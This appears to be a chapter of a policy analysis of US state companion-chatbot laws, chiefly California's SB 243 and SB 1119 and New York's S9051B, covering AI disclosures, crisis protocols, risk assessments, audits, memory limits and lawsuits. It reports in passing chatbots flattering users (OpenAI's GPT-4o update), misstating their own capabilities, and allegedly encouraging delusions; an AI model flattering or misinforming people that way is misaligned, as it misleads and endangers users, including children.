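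### A notice, a crisis protocol and a yearly count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must clearly disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services, and must publish the details. If it knows that a user is under 18, it must say that the chatbot is AI, repeat this every three hours along with a suggestion to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual content.

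From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that companies will need logs to count the referrals accurately.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. If a company reports twice as many referrals as the year before, it may have more users, more of them may be in distress, or a new filter may be more sensitive. The law doesn't require companies to report the number of users or the date of any change to the filter.

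SB 243 also contains nothing about versions, memory or training. In June 2025, Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* described a version of the bill that would also have stopped companies from using chatbots to boost engagement. That rule could have affected the kind of training Meta used for its AI characters. Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it, and it lost some support in the process, according to Governing.

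### Twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table shows the laws as they stood on 1 September, before the governors of California and New York signed the stricter laws described below.

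| Type of duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI | All 12 | Some require one notice, others repeated reminders |
| Have a protocol for suicidal users | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs |
| Give minors extra protection | 10, all except New York and Rhode Island | Connecticut bans offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harms |
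| Do not pose as a licensed professional | Several | Colorado's rule extends to dietitians and lawyers |
| Report regularly on the crisis protocol | At least 5: California, Colorado, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington | Some reports go to a state office, others to the public |

State rules differ most on reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states that require a reminder every three hours for all users and four, including California, that require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

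Tobey and colleagues identify four themes in these laws, none of which concerns changes after release. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) does not mention updates or retraining, and neither does the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). California's SB 1119 does address changes after release.

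The other laws still apply to an updated chatbot. If a new snapshot stopped referring suicidal users to a crisis line, the company would be breaking Oregon's law whether or not it had announced the update. But Oregon doesn't require the company to test the new snapshot before releasing it, or to tell anyone that it has replaced the old one. The annual report must describe the crisis protocol, so a reader could compare two years' reports and find changes to the protocol, but not to the model.

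Oregon, unusually, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from materially misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data to a minor, even when the minor asks directly. Chatbots often get such facts wrong, as Vasilyev's tests of Claude showed.

### Whether the notices change behaviour

The clearest evidence that an AI notice changes behaviour comes from people who would not otherwise have known they were talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Without that notice, the chatbot sold as well as experienced staff.

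A notice can also change how people feel about the same words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written replies, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI.

Neither experiment tested a reminder every three hours on someone who had deliberately opened a companion app. Such a person already knows that the chatbot is AI, so the reminder adds little information. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that reminders may do little for these users and could upset people who are isolated and attached to a chatbot. The article does not report a trial, but lawmakers have not produced one showing that the reminders work either. The first notice is easy to justify because it prevents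 deception, but the case for repeating it every hour is much weaker.

### When an update needs a new assessment

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because it depends on what a system can do rather than what the company designed it for. In California, the definition would cover Wren, the fictional Portuguese companion chatbot, which falls outside the EU's high-risk rules because of its intended purpose.

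Most of the duties apply only to companies that let children use their chatbots. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 these companies must carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The companies must summarise their test results, describe their methods and reduce the risks they find.

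A company that used only public benchmarks has to justify this in its assessment. This rule is sensible because public tests often missed the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments. However, the law doesn't prescribe any tests. OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, so an assessment based on its existing tests might have looked reassuring.

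The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". If Wren's company replaced its licensed model with a newer one, the company would almost certainly need a new assessment. A rewritten system prompt could also count, since the definition is not limited to changes in the weights.

Wren's monthly retraining is harder to classify. Each month's snapshot is a new version, but it may not change performance materially. The company would have to measure the change to find out, and the law gives no threshold. Twelve small changes could also add up to a large one without any of them requiring an assessment. Wren's memory may also lead it to treat a 16-year-old very differently after six months of conversations, even though the company has released no update.

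An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required a risk assessment every year. That would have been better for catching slow drift, while the final rule is better for catching a large change because the company must assess the risks before the release. California could have required both at little extra cost.

The law lets companies use one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots, or reuse one written for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. This saves a company with thousands of AI characters from writing thousands of documents. But the law doesn't specify how similar the chatbots must be, or require the assessment to name the snapshot it covers. An assessment could therefore have the same fault as the GPT-5 system card, which gives scores for families of models.

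### Memory, praise and children's conversations

SB 1119 also regulates how a chatbot adapts to a child. By default, the company must switch off "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can switch it on. Users aged 16 or over may reopen a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law is also one of the few to recognise that a chatbot can become less safe while its weights stay the same. It refers to the risk that memory will degrade a company's safety measures, for example by bringing up earlier exchanges on a dangerous subject.

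Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving children praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". An instruction in the system prompt would probably not be enough, since the career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied often praised users despite a similar instruction.

The rules on personal information could limit training on children's conversations. A company may use what a child tells the chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal obligations. Wren's company would struggle to argue that it needs a 15-year-old's conversations to train next month's version. It might say that retraining is part of maintaining the service, and a court may have to decide.

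SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, including the reminder every three hours, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. California's chatbot laws may therefore protect children less during those six months than they did in 2026.

### What the auditors check and who reads the results

Existing chatbots need their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, and then one every two years. After the first audit, a company also needs another before it releases a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the company a reason to find no increase. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers many makers of specialist companion apps, including any real company the size of Wren's.

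The auditor must examine whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and describe the tests behind the company's safety measures. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot independently or to check that the assessed version is the one in use. An auditor could do both, because the company must hand over all documents reasonably necessary for the audit. The company must keep those documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

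| Record | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company, and the auditor where the audit requires it |
| Child safety policy | Everyone, but only as a high-level description |
| Full audit report | The auditor and the company; the attorney general on request, if there is cause |
| Summary of the audit findings | The attorney general, within 30 business days |
| High-level summary of the audit | Everyone, within 90 days |
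| Conversations showing serious self-harm or a risk of it, after a death, serious self-harm or a crisis alert to parents | The company, which must keep them for at least three years; a parent may be able to request them |

When the attorney general asks for a full report, the company may remove trade secrets and private details but must explain why. The state must keep the report confidential. The final law gives outside researchers no special access, although an April 2026 draft, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, included a process for qualified researchers.

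The rule on keeping conversations would help families, who often discover the harm months later. It does not cover the model snapshot, system prompt or memory in use at the time, so investigators could read what the chatbot wrote to a child but might be unable to reproduce it.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed that bill too, according to CIO Dive. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, the shorter version applies, and the lead auditor does not have to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office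 of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and $15,000 if it is intentional. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Families can sue over harm from failures such as a missing crisis protocol or inadequate measures against flattery, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

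### New York's limits on flattery and on old confidences

New York's S9051B bans twelve chatbot features for minors rather than requiring assessments. It covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies may still offer the banned features to adults, but they must first establish, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor.

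One of the banned features, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is producing output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". California limits its rule to disproportionate praise and asks for reasonable measures, but New York's ban has neither qualification. No company can promise that a chatbot will never flatter anyone, because the software draws its answers at random. If 1 per cent of replies are flattering and a teenager receives 50 a day, the chance of at least one flattering reply in a day is

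1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. Over a week it is 97 per cent. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't make clear whether each reply counts as one. In practice the attorney general is more likely to pursue a company whose chatbot flatters children constantly, but a company reading the text cannot rely on that.

Another banned feature is the use of information about the user's mental or physical health, well-being or other personal matters if it comes from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. The ban would stop a chatbot from bringing up a teenager's confession of loneliness a month later to keep a conversation going. It would also seem to stop a homework chatbot from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia.

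The same rule might make chatbots less safe in a crisis. If a 15-year-old writes on Monday about wanting to die and asks on Wednesday how many painkillers are in a packet, the first message makes the second alarming, but the ban has no exception for safety. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and would do well to address a safety exception early, because OpenAI already uses summaries of earlier conversations to detect such risks.

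The ban covers what a chatbot does during a conversation, so it probably doesn't stop a company from using a minor's messages in batch retraining afterwards. But the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a chatbot retrained every month, that could mean destroying every snapshot since the violation. To identify those snapshots, the company would need a record of which conversations went into which training set.

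Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, called the law the strongest in the country. It limits what a chatbot may do to a child more strictly than California's law does, but it requires no testing before an update, no audit and no public report. The attorney general will depend largely on complaints and investigations to learn that a chatbot has become more flattering. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum found the prohibitions "broadly worded and somewhat undefined", as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

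### Patchwork laws, age checks and trade secrets

Supporters say that children are already being harmed and that Congress has not acted. Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Adam's Law had bipartisan support and passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. Supporters of audits can also point out that companies have rarely volunteered this kind of information.

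The chatbot laws that states have passed are "more alike than they are different", Eichen and Leong wrote in June 2026 in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Companies object that they will have to follow dozens of different rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. But a company can satisfy most of the reminder rules by following the strictest one everywhere. The newer California and New York laws differ more, especially on memory.

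A company may respond by giving users different settings in different states, which would be legal and fairly cheap but would make chatbots harder to inspect. A researcher in Texas with an adult account might be unable to reproduce an answer given to a 16-year-old in New York, because the two accounts would have different rules for memory, praise and emotional questions.

The argument over age checks is more difficult. In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that companies cannot verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy. California reduces the problem by having phones and app stores pass on an age bracket instead of a birth date. On the web, where the age bracket may be missing, California's proposed rules allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic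 methods. New York requires at least one method that either doesn't use a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it generally requires immediate deletion of the data.

These safeguards help, but adults still have to give up some privacy to get the ordinary product. A company in California can avoid checking ages by applying the children's protections to everyone, including the default limit of two hours a day, but few will want to do that.

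The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of S9051B in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools and that its definitions were too broad. The final law exempts customer service and some research and technical tools, but only if they cannot discuss anything else. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if a pupil uses it for algebra.

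Companies can reasonably worry about trade secrets in an audit, because it may involve unreleased models and the exact workings of safety filters. California lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on the premises. These limits protect companies without preventing a thorough audit. Companies have a weaker case for hiding the results from the public, because they could publish the date of an update and the main risks found without revealing how their models work.

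### Google's part in the bills

In March 2026, Transformer reported that bills in six states closely resembled Oregon's law but added exceptions. Five excluded chatbots built into another service, which could have exempted popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by users and narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a minor.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested amendments at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the bills, but did not establish who wrote them. Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, though he described Google as consistent about what it wanted. In September, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write the safety rules to exempt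 some of their key products.

Companies routinely suggest wording to legislators, and they often understand the technology better than legislators do. The exceptions are still a good reason for suspicion, because a child can become attached to a chatbot inside a messaging app as easily as to one in a separate app. Meta's AI characters were available inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills, some after amendments, while Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak laws would let legislators believe they had solved the problem, but California and New York both passed stricter laws within about a year of their first ones.

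### Federal pre-emption and voluntary audits

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 it considered a moratorium on state AI regulation. Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, called the moratorium irresponsible. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law to override them. The order said the proposal should not override state child safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

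By August 2026, the KIDS Act had passed the House of Representatives and two other federal chatbot bills had passed committees, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). In late October, LaCasse still described the states as acting while the federal government had not. State laws therefore remain the main source of specific duties for chatbot companies, but a federal law could change this before California's first audits are due in 2029.

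In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. According to its announcement, *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, the FTC asked how the companies made money from engagement, used personal information from conversations, and tested for harm before and after release.

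These questions cover much of what outsiders want to know about chatbots that learn after deployment. The FTC asked them under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

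The White House is moving faster, though without legal force. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired auditors. Even so, the auditors could start two years before California's first deadline. Their usefulness will depend on whether they can examine updates as well as major releases, and on who reads their findings.

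### What lawsuits can bring out

States can also sue companies under existing consumer protection laws. In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that it exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

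These allegations remain unproven, but the cases could reveal a lot about how ChatGPT changed. OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the public learned more only months later, when employees talked to reporters. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the states can request test results, A/B test records, rejected versions and staff messages, and a court can order the company to produce them.

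A changing chatbot also makes such a case harder to prove. To show that a statement about safety was misleading, a state has to compare it with what the company knew about the version in use at the time. A transcript from April 2025 is weak evidence about a promise made that November, after OpenAI had replaced the default model. Lawyers will need the snapshot, system prompt and memory behind each important conversation, and may find that the company did not keep them all.

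The public may never see the evidence produced in discovery. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before trial, as when Google and Character.AI settled several suits in January 2026. Discovery can also take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in July 2026 they were still disputing which ChatGPT conversations the newspaper's lawyers could read.
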